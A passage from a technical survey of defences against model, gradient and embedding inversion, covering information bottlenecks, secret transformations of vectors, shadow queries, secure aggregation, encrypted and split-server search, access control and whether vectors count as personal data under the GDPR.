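The history of model inversion suggests that a defense that stops one attack may not stop later ones. In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues suggested rounding the confidence scores that a model returns, and sufficiently coarse rounding defeated their own attack on faces. A later attack, BREP-MI (described above), reconstructs faces even when the model returns only the predicted name without a score, which is the coarsest possible rounding.

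### Training a network to conceal its inputs

Compression discards detail without regard to what it reveals. A network can instead learn which information to discard. Wang, Zhang and Jia (2020) proposed this for trained models in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*. Their defence, MID, limits the mutual information between a model's input and its output, which is the average number of bits that the output reveals about the input. A name alone carries few bits, but a full list of confidence scores can reveal more about a photograph, such as the pose or the lighting. MID minimises

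prediction error + λ · I(input; output),

where I is the mutual information and λ sets how strongly training penalises it.

Calculating I exactly is impractical for a deep network, so MID uses an information bottleneck, a layer that computes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of its outputs, then passes on a random number drawn from the normal distribution they define. The penalty for each output is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which gives an upper limit on the average information that passes through. If μ is always 0 and σ is always 1, the penalty is zero, because the random number doesn't depend on the input. If μ is 2 and σ is 0.1, the number is much more informative and the penalty is about 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits.

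A large λ also removes information that the network needs for its predictions. A network that recognises people must respond to their typical features, and model inversion recovers those features. MID can reduce the detail in a reconstruction, but it can't stop a useful face recognition model from revealing some information about faces.

Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2022) used the same kind of bottleneck against gradient inversion in *PRECODE*. They inserted it into the network that the clients train, usually near the output. The client's gradient then depends on random numbers that the attacker doesn't know, which hinders ordinary gradient matching just as dropout does.

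In model inversion, information about the input has to pass through the bottleneck to reach the output. In federated learning, however, the server also receives the gradients of the layers before the bottleneck, which process the original input. If the first layer is fully connected, the server can still recover an isolated example x by dividing a neuron's weight gradient, cx, by its bias gradient, c, because the random numbers change c but not x. For x = (1, 2), one draw might give a weight gradient of (0.5, 1.0) and a bias gradient of 0.5, and another might give (−0.3, −0.6) and −0.3, but the ratio is (1, 2) both times.

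This shortcut isn't available in other networks, but Scheliga and colleagues later found a more general weakness in their own defence. The random numbers mainly disturb the gradients of the bottleneck and the layers after it. An attacker who leaves those gradients out of the comparison can match the remaining ones as usual.

*Soteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) has a similar weakness, because it changes the gradient of only one fully connected layer. The client removes the features entering that layer that would help an attacker most and affect the prediction least. In *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage* (2022), Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues broke both Soteria and PRECODE with attacks adapted to each, and found the defences weakest early in training. Du and colleagues also consider the two defences less effective against current attacks.

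CENSOR, the 2025 defence from the previous section, changes the whole gradient. The client tries random changes perpendicular to its true gradient and picks one that still trains the model well. An attacker should therefore not be able to defeat it just by ignoring a single layer.

The bottleneck is better suited to vertical federated learning, where an organisation's features have to pass through it before they reach the coordinator, much as in MID's original setting. In *Mutual Information Regularization for Vertical Federated Learning*, Zou, Liu and Zhang (2023) limited the mutual information between each organisation's private data and the vectors it sends. The defence worked against existing attacks on both features and labels, but the early evidence for PRECODE and Soteria was of the same kind.

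For text embeddings, Song and Raghunathan proposed adversarial training in 2020. The developer trains the embedder together with a simulated attacker that tries to recover the words. The attacker learns to reduce its errors, while the embedder learns to do its own task well and increase the attacker's errors. The embedder minimises

task error − λ · attacker's error.

This defence is not guaranteed to work against a different attacker, or against one that trains for longer after the embedder is finished. Chen and colleagues call it ineffective when the embedder is a black box. A company that buys embeddings from a paid service can't retrain the embedder to use it.

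There is some evidence that training can make an embedder harder to invert without harming search. Zhuang and colleagues trained two embedders for search with the same settings, one starting from BERT and the other from SimLM, which is unusually easy to invert. Both found an answer among the top ten passages for 75% of questions. Vec2text recovered 63.1% of passages exactly from the SimLM version but 43.0% from the BERT version, which is still far from safe.

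### Secret scaling, rotation and shuffling

A third approach keeps all the information but transforms the vectors with a secret key. Zhuang and colleagues suggested that an embedding service could give each customer a secret linear transformation, and tested the simplest kind, multiplying every vector by −2.6. Their search system ranks documents by the dot product of the query and document vectors. Multiplying both vectors by −2.6 multiplies every score by 6.76, so the ranking stays the same. The attacker's decoder, which was built for ordinary vectors, had a BLEU score of 1.1 instead of 85.3.

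Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, point out that an attacker can undo the scaling by dividing each vector by its length. They consider the defence equivalent to no defence and did not test it separately. Dividing by length removes the 2.6 but leaves the minus sign, so the attacker has to try both signs. It can also discard useful information if an embedder's vectors naturally differ in length. In that case, the attacker can embed similar texts and compare the average length of their vectors with that of the stored vectors to get a good estimate of the secret factor.

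A rotation is a stronger key because it has many more possible settings, and in 768 dimensions there are too many for an attacker to guess the right one. Rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so search works exactly as before. For example, turning (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) by 90 degrees gives (−0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and the dot product is 0.6 in both cases.

An attacker who knows some of the original texts can calculate a secret rotation of their embeddings. A database may contain public documents, or the attacker may be able to add a document and find its vector later. If each embedding has 768 numbers, the attacker can solve for the whole rotation with 768 independent pairs of original and rotated vectors. Shuffling the numbers within each vector is a special case, and a single pair reveals the entire shuffle as long as the numbers all differ. For example, if a known text has the embedding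 (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and its stored vector is (0.9, 0.4, 0.2), the attacker can see where each number went.

ALGEN, Chen and colleagues' attack, doesn't need the key because it already fits a map W from the victim's vectors to the attacker's. Let the rows of V be the original vectors and suppose the owner stores VT, where T is any invertible matrix. The map T⁻¹W then gives VT·T⁻¹W = VW, the same converted vectors as before. The attacker fits this new map to the stored vectors in the usual way and may never notice the transformation.

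Chen and colleagues tested shuffling and WET, a linear transformation that other researchers had designed as a watermark to reveal when someone copies an embedding service. They made WET's matrix invertible so that the owner can recover the original vectors. The table gives ALGEN's ROUGE-L scores with 1,000 known pairs. Random vectors scored 12.4.

| Victim's embedder | Numbers per vector | No defence | WET | Shuffling |
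|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 768 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 35.3 |
| GTR | 768 | 37.4 | 35.6 | 31.0 |
| Multilingual BERT | 768 | 35.5 | 34.4 | 30.3 |
| ada-002 | 1,536 | 38.2 | 31.7 | 33.9 |

The attack kept most of its success in every case. WET had the largest effect on ada-002, perhaps because 1,000 pairs are too few to determine a map for vectors of 1,536 numbers. It also lowered the accuracy of a classifier that used these embeddings from 74.5% to 64.5%.

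Shuffling lowered the scores by 4 to 8 points for all four embedders, although by the algebra above a fixed shuffle shouldn't affect the attack at all. The converted vectors were as close to the attacker's own embeddings as without the defence, so the map evidently undid the shuffle. Chen and colleagues don't explain why the decoded text was still worse.

If the attacker has no pairs, a secret rotation is much harder to undo, but the stolen vectors still reveal which documents resemble each other. Vec2vec, the translation method described earlier, learns to align two sets of vectors from such relationships alone. It would treat a rotated embedder like any other unknown embedder, so an attacker with tens of thousands of vectors might be able to translate them.

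Secret transformations suit embeddings because only the owner has to interpret the stored vectors. In federated learning, the server has to add up many clients' gradients and apply the result, so a client's secret must cancel out in the sum, as in secure aggregation. A trained model has to produce answers outsiders can use, which leaves little room for a secret transformation.

### Storing questions in place of documents

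SHAQ, the defence that Feng, Ma and colleagues published in September 2026, doesn't store embeddings of the documents at all. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes a varied set of questions and search phrases that the document could answer. For a cancer study, one of them was "TSPAN7 expression in multiple myeloma plasma cells".
2. A clustering algorithm sorts these "shadow queries" into ten groups by meaning, and the system picks one at random from each group.
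3. The embedder turns the ten queries into vectors, which the system mixes with those of other documents and stores in random order.
4. When a user's question matches a shadow query, a separate table identifies the document it came from.

An attacker who inverts a stolen vector recovers a shadow query instead of the document. Feng, Ma and colleagues tested this with vec2text and GTR-base on ten search datasets, cutting every document to 32 tokens. For comparison, they added random noise to ordinary embeddings, at a level of 0.01 chosen to give similar search quality. The table shows how much of the documents' wording the attacker recovered, averaged over the datasets.

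| Defence | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| None | 91.2 |
| Noise of 0.01 | 39.5 |
| SHAQ | 27.1 |
| SHAQ, adaptive attacker | 33.8 |

The adaptive attacker knows how SHAQ works, including its settings, and has the language model that wrote the queries. The attacker tries to recover all ten queries for a document and then reconstruct the document from them. This attack recovered more than the ordinary attack on SHAQ but less than the ordinary attack on noisy embeddings. The comparison favours noise, since an attacker who adapts to noise would probably also recover somewhat more, as Zhuang and colleagues' retrained decoder did.

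Search quality changed little on most datasets, with NDCG@10 between 0.075 lower and 0.038 higher than without a defence. The largest loss was on ArguAna, where each query is a long argument and the task is to find a counterargument. Such a query may have little in common with a short question. SHAQ also multiplies the number of stored vectors by ten.

ROUGE-1 measures shared words, so it may understate what SHAQ reveals. The shadow queries have to mention a document's main facts, or users couldn't find the document by searching for those facts. On average, about 65% of a document's words appeared in its ten queries. If one query for a medical record were "Anna Weber leukaemia diagnosis", a thief who inverted its vector would learn the patient's name and illness.

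## Encryption, secure aggregation and control of access

Noise and compression still leave an attacker with something to invert. Encryption can stop the attacker from reading the gradient or vector at all, but the system must still be able to use the encrypted data. That is much easier in federated learning, where the server needs only a sum of gradients, than in search.

### Masks that cancel in a sum

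Secure aggregation gives a server the sum of its clients' updates without revealing any individual update. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, designed a version for phones. Every pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose clients A, B and C hold the numbers 5, 2 and 4. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 123 becomes 23 and −5 becomes 95. A and B agree on the mask 37, A and C on 81, and B and C on 30.

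| Client | Private number | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +37 + 81 | 23 |
| B | 2 | −37 + 30 | 95 |
| C | 4 | −81 − 30 | 93 |

The three messages add up to 211, which wraps around to 11, the sum of 5, 2 and 4. Each mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so the server can't learn anything about A's number from the 23.

Real updates are long lists of fractions, so clients first round them to whole numbers. Each pair of clients agrees on a short secret, which both expand into a mask as long as the update. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit numbers per update, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks.

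Phones often lose their connection. If C drops out, the messages from A and B add up to 18 instead of 7, because C's masks no longer cancel. Clients prepare for this by giving each other encrypted pieces of their secrets. The server can collect enough pieces from the remaining clients to calculate C's masks and subtract them.

If C was only slow, its message arrives after the server already has C's shared masks, so the server can read C's number. To prevent this, each client adds a second, private mask. For any client, the others will help the server remove either the shared masks or the private one, but never both.

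The work of masking grows quickly with the number of clients, since 1,000 clients form almost 500,000 pairs. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies reconstructing missing masks as a major bottleneck. In one later protocol, each client shares masks with only a few others. *DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) replaces masks with a small committee of clients. Each client splits its update into pieces that reveal nothing separately and sends one to each committee member. Each member adds up the pieces it receives, and the server reconstructs the total from these sums. Mehmood and colleagues report that, for 100,000 clients with 100,000 numbers each, this is 4.6 times as fast as the previous best protocol.

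Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, could also add up the updates. But *Flamingo* (2023) explains that encrypting such long lists of numbers and jointly decrypting the result would take a great deal of computation, whereas adding a mask takes about as little as encryption can.

### What the sum still reveals

A single client's gradient can show which words that person typed. Bonawitz and colleagues note that after secure aggregation, the server learns only that at least one client typed a given word, not which client.

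In FedSGD, adding up clients' gradients has the same effect as using a larger batch. Ten hospitals with 12 images each together produce the gradient of a batch of 120. The peeling attack described earlier recovered about 95% of ImageNet batches of 128 from a suitable network, so these hospitals might still be at risk. The server wouldn't know which hospital an image came from unless the image showed it. A thousand phones with ten images each would produce a batch of 10,000, which is far too large for that attack.

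Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, calculated an upper limit on how much information the sum of clients' updates contains about one client's data. The limit for each round is roughly inversely proportional to the number of clients. For a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, they estimated that 20 clients were enough to bring the leakage below 5% of the information in a batch. Larger batches reduced the leakage and more training rounds increased it.

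The calculation assumes that all clients' data come from the same distribution, which is unlikely for, say, a children's hospital and a cancer clinic. It also gives only an average. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) points out that a worst-case guarantee is stronger because it also covers unlikely situations. For example, if only one person types a rare surname, the sum reveals it however many others take part.

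*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) tested gradient inversion using only aggregated gradients and still extracted general characteristics of the clients' data, a less serious leak than recovering individual texts. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi note that secure aggregation also doesn't reliably stop membership inference. An active server can weaken its protection further.

Developers often combine secure aggregation with differential privacy. If 100 clients each add independent noise at one-tenth of the required level, the sum has the full level, because the total noise grows with the square root of the number of clients. Without secure aggregation, the server would receive each update with only a tenth of the required noise.

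### Why search needs something different

A search has to compare the query with individual documents, so it can't work from the sum of their vectors. Suppose two documents have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to (1, 1). The queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) match different documents, but each has a dot product of 1 with the sum, so the result doesn't show which document matches.

Disk encryption protects stored vectors if someone steals the disk. But the database must decrypt the vectors to compare them, so the host or an intruder in the running system can read them.

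The table compares methods that let a database search protected vectors or queries.

| Method | Can the host read the stored vectors? | Can the host read the query? | What a search still reveals to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic scoring of an encrypted query | Yes | No | When someone searches and how many documents they fetch |
| Vectors split between two servers | No, unless the servers cooperate | No, unless the servers cooperate | Depending on the version, which documents are possible matches |
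| Distance-preserving encryption | Only in encrypted form | Only in encrypted form | Which entries match |
| Trusted hardware | No, if the hardware is secure | No, if the hardware is secure | Possibly which parts of memory the search reads |
| Shadow queries | Yes, but they represent questions about the documents | Yes | Which entries match |

### Scoring an encrypted query

With homomorphic encryption, a server can compute a similarity score without reading the query. Suppose a document's vector is (2, 3) and a user sends encrypted versions of 4 and 1. The server multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 3, and adds the results to get an encrypted 11, which only the user can decrypt.

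Tremblay Thibault, Killijian and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers*, use this method to hide doctors' questions from the company that runs a medical reference. The search has two rounds:

1. The doctor's computer sends an encrypted query. The server returns an encrypted score for every passage, and the computer decrypts the scores and picks the highest.
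2. The computer sends an encrypted list with a 1 for the chosen passage and a 0 for every other. The server multiplies the list by the passages, which gives an encrypted copy of the chosen one.

The server processes every passage in both rounds, so it can't tell which one the doctor read. Processing them all takes time. The table shows how long one search takes on a 48-core server, with the user's computer limited to one core.

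| Passages | Server time | User's computer | Server cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,510 | 2.5 seconds | 0.9 seconds | $0.005 |
| 100,000 | 34 seconds | 12.5 seconds | $0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4 minutes | 1.7 minutes | $0.65 |

These figures use vectors rounded to three bits per number, which reduces the computation needed. The rounding lowered search quality by 1–3% for five of six embedders on two medical collections. Tremblay Thibault and colleagues estimate that searching a clinical reference would take one to three minutes, and searching PubMed's 40 million abstracts four to six hours.

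The server spends most of its time proving that it used the correct passages. In one test, scoring 7,510 passages took 15 milliseconds without the proof and 1.18 seconds with it. A user who trusts the server to follow the protocol could omit the proof, but a dishonest server could then return a faulty answer and learn about the query from how the user's computer reacts.

This method doesn't protect the stored vectors from inversion. The provider keeps both the vectors and the passages in readable form, so a thief who copies the database gets both. Such a theft matters little if the passages come from a published medical reference, but a great deal if they are patient records.

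In *PRAG* (2026), the owner also encrypts the document vectors before uploading them. The server sorts the encrypted vectors into clusters and builds a graph within each one, so that a search can follow links between similar documents instead of checking them all. The path through the graph depends on the query, so the host may learn something by observing it. The system also gets its query vectors from OpenAI's embedder, so OpenAI sees the question even though encryption hides it from the database host.

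*GoldenRetriever* (2026) illustrates how much computation homomorphic search still requires. Its tests use small candidate sets, each with two relevant documents and some irrelevant ones, instead of complete collections, so the results don't show whether the method is practical for a large database.

### Splitting the index between two servers

Random masks can protect stored vectors if two servers hold different parts of the data. *Spruce* (Hua and Xiao, 2026) trains a network to summarise each document's vector as a 128-bit code, so that similar documents get codes that differ in few positions. The owner then splits each code into two random-looking shares and gives one to each server.

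Suppose a document's code is 1001. One server holds the random share 0110 and the other holds 1111. The shares differ exactly where the code has a 1. The user splits the query 1011 in the same way, into 1100 and 0111, and sends one share to each server. Each server compares its document share with its query share and writes a 1 wherever they differ. The first server gets 1010 and the second gets 1000. These results differ only in the third position, as do the document and the query.

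Neither server alone can read the document, the query or the comparison. The servers exchange masked messages to count the differences between the query and each document, and to find the documents whose count is below a fixed limit. The user's computer receives both shares of those documents' full vectors and ranks the documents. It then fetches the best ones without revealing which it chose.

For a million documents, comparing the full vectors directly would take over nine minutes and 88 GB of communication, while comparing the short codes takes 0.48 seconds and 86 MB. On four collections of 383,000 to 5.4 million documents, the complete search took 0.2 to 3 seconds and kept 95–98% of the original search quality. An earlier system that also splits the vectors between two servers but compares them in full took 1.4 to 22 seconds on the same machine.

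Hua and Xiao ran both servers on one machine with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The comparison takes 27 rounds of messages on the smallest collection, so a 20-millisecond delay per round would add about half a second.

The servers still learn which documents are possible matches, typically several hundred to about 2,000 per search. They see only random position numbers, but documents that often appear together are probably similar. Hua and Xiao used these co-occurrences to predict ten neighbours for each document. With realistic queries, 2–7% of the predictions were right, compared with 10–28% after 20,000 queries designed to cover the collection. The predictions reveal no text, but someone who already knew one document could guess the topics of others.

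A faster version searches only about a fifth of the collection. The user's computer picks the most promising groups of documents, and the servers process them without learning which groups they are. The search takes 0.06 to 1.1 seconds, keeps 94–97% of search quality and doesn't reveal the documents' permanent positions to the servers.

The protection depends on the two servers not sharing data. Hua and Xiao consider this realistic if competing companies run the servers, but an attacker who breaks into both can combine the shares and invert the vectors.

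Hua and Xiao also tested RemoteRAG, in which one server stores readable vectors and receives a noisy query. The noise was only about 5% as long as the query vector, so the noisy query had a cosine similarity of about 0.999 with the original. Kim and colleagues' Zero2Text attack tolerated much stronger noise, so RemoteRAG's noise probably wouldn't prevent inversion of the query. A search took 5 to 14 seconds, mostly on larger collections than those in the homomorphic tests above.

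### Encrypted indexes and trusted hardware

Some encryption methods let a single server compare encrypted vectors directly. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (2026) describes a system in which the server finds the encrypted vectors closest to an encrypted query. The user's side adds noise to the query before encrypting it, requests extra results to make up for the noise, and re-ranks the results.

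The server can't read the vectors without the key, but it sees which entries match each query. Over time, it can learn which documents are popular and which tend to appear together. The noise makes these patterns less precise but doesn't remove them.

Some processors, known as trusted hardware, can run a program in a protected area of memory that the computer's owner can't read. Before sending any data, a user can check a signed statement from the processor about which program is running. Elkordy and colleagues mention systems that use Intel's version, SGX, for secure aggregation. A vector database could likewise decrypt and compare vectors only inside the protected area.

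A program inside a trusted execution environment works on unencrypted data, so it avoids the heavy calculations of homomorphic encryption. However, the host may still observe which parts of memory the program reads, and users have to trust the manufacturer and hope that the processor has no exploitable flaws. Hua and Xiao designed their system to work without trusted hardware.

### What shadow queries leave exposed

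SHAQ, described in the previous section, replaces each document's vector with the vectors of ten questions that the document could answer. It uses no encryption, so search runs as usual, but the host receives every user's query vector and can try to invert it.

The owner also has to protect the table that links the stored vectors to documents. In the adaptive attack that Feng, Ma and colleagues tested, the attacker didn't have this table, so they looked for a document's ten vectors by starting from one and assuming that the nine most similar vectors belonged to the same document. Many of those guesses were probably wrong, because SHAQ picks questions about different aspects of a document. An attacker who also stole the table could group the vectors perfectly. The tested attack also used the existing vec2text decoder, and a decoder trained on short questions might recover more.

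The tenfold increase in storage is hard to avoid because search quality falls with fewer questions per document. On a collection of scientific abstracts, search quality (NDCG@10) was 0.281 with ten questions per document, 0.234 with five and 0.174 with one, compared with 0.243 without a defence. Feng, Ma and colleagues cut the abstracts to 32 tokens for these tests. With complete abstracts, search quality was 0.649 with SHAQ and 0.592 without it, but they couldn't test inversion on complete abstracts because the decoder handles only short texts.

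### Who can export, query and delete

Access control is simpler than any of these methods and works alongside them. A user who searches a database needs the matching documents, not their vectors, so most accounts don't need permission to export vectors. This restriction matters most when the embedder is secret, because the vec2vec attack, which needs no queries to the embedder, worked well only with tens of thousands of stolen vectors. Backups and caches need the same restrictions as the database.

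A company can also limit how many texts each account may embed, though this only helps if the embedder is private. Suppose the limit is 1,000 a day. Zero2Text needs about 2,180 queries to reconstruct each text, so each one would take more than two days. ZSinvert needs up to 290,000 queries per text, which could take most of a year. But ALGEN needs at most 1,000 pairs of texts and vectors in total, so an attacker could collect them in one day and then decode any number of stolen vectors.

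An account that can both add documents and read their vectors is especially risky, because it can create pairs of documents and vectors without using the embedder directly. Granting these permissions to separate accounts prevents this.

When an organisation deletes a document, it must also delete the document's vector, or someone could use the vector to reconstruct the text. It must also delete copies in backups and vectors from retired embedders. With SHAQ, it has to find and delete all ten vectors, which requires the separate table. If the organisation encrypts each document's vectors with a key used only for that document, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable.

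Mu and colleagues list homomorphic encryption and access control that adapts to the situation as ways to protect stored data in their survey of retrieval security. OWASP's 2025 entry on vector and embedding weaknesses lists embedding inversion as a risk and recommends databases that check each user's permissions, strict separation between groups of users, and detailed search logs.

### Are vectors and updates personal data?

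Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, information is personal data if it relates to someone who can be identified by means reasonably likely to be used. Being unreadable to people therefore doesn't make a vector anonymous. Vec2text recovered 89% of full names from embeddings of short clinical notes, so it would be hard to argue that such embeddings are anonymous when an attacker can query the embedder.

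The case for treating a single share as personal data is weaker in a system such as Spruce, because the share is random and reveals nothing without the other one. But the owner can combine the shares, and so still holds personal data.

European authorities have applied similar reasoning to trained models. The European Data Protection Board concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, directly or through queries, is insignificant. The Swedish authority's 2023 assessment, described earlier, used a similar test. Under this approach, a better attack can change the legal status of a vector or an update even if the stored numbers stay the same.
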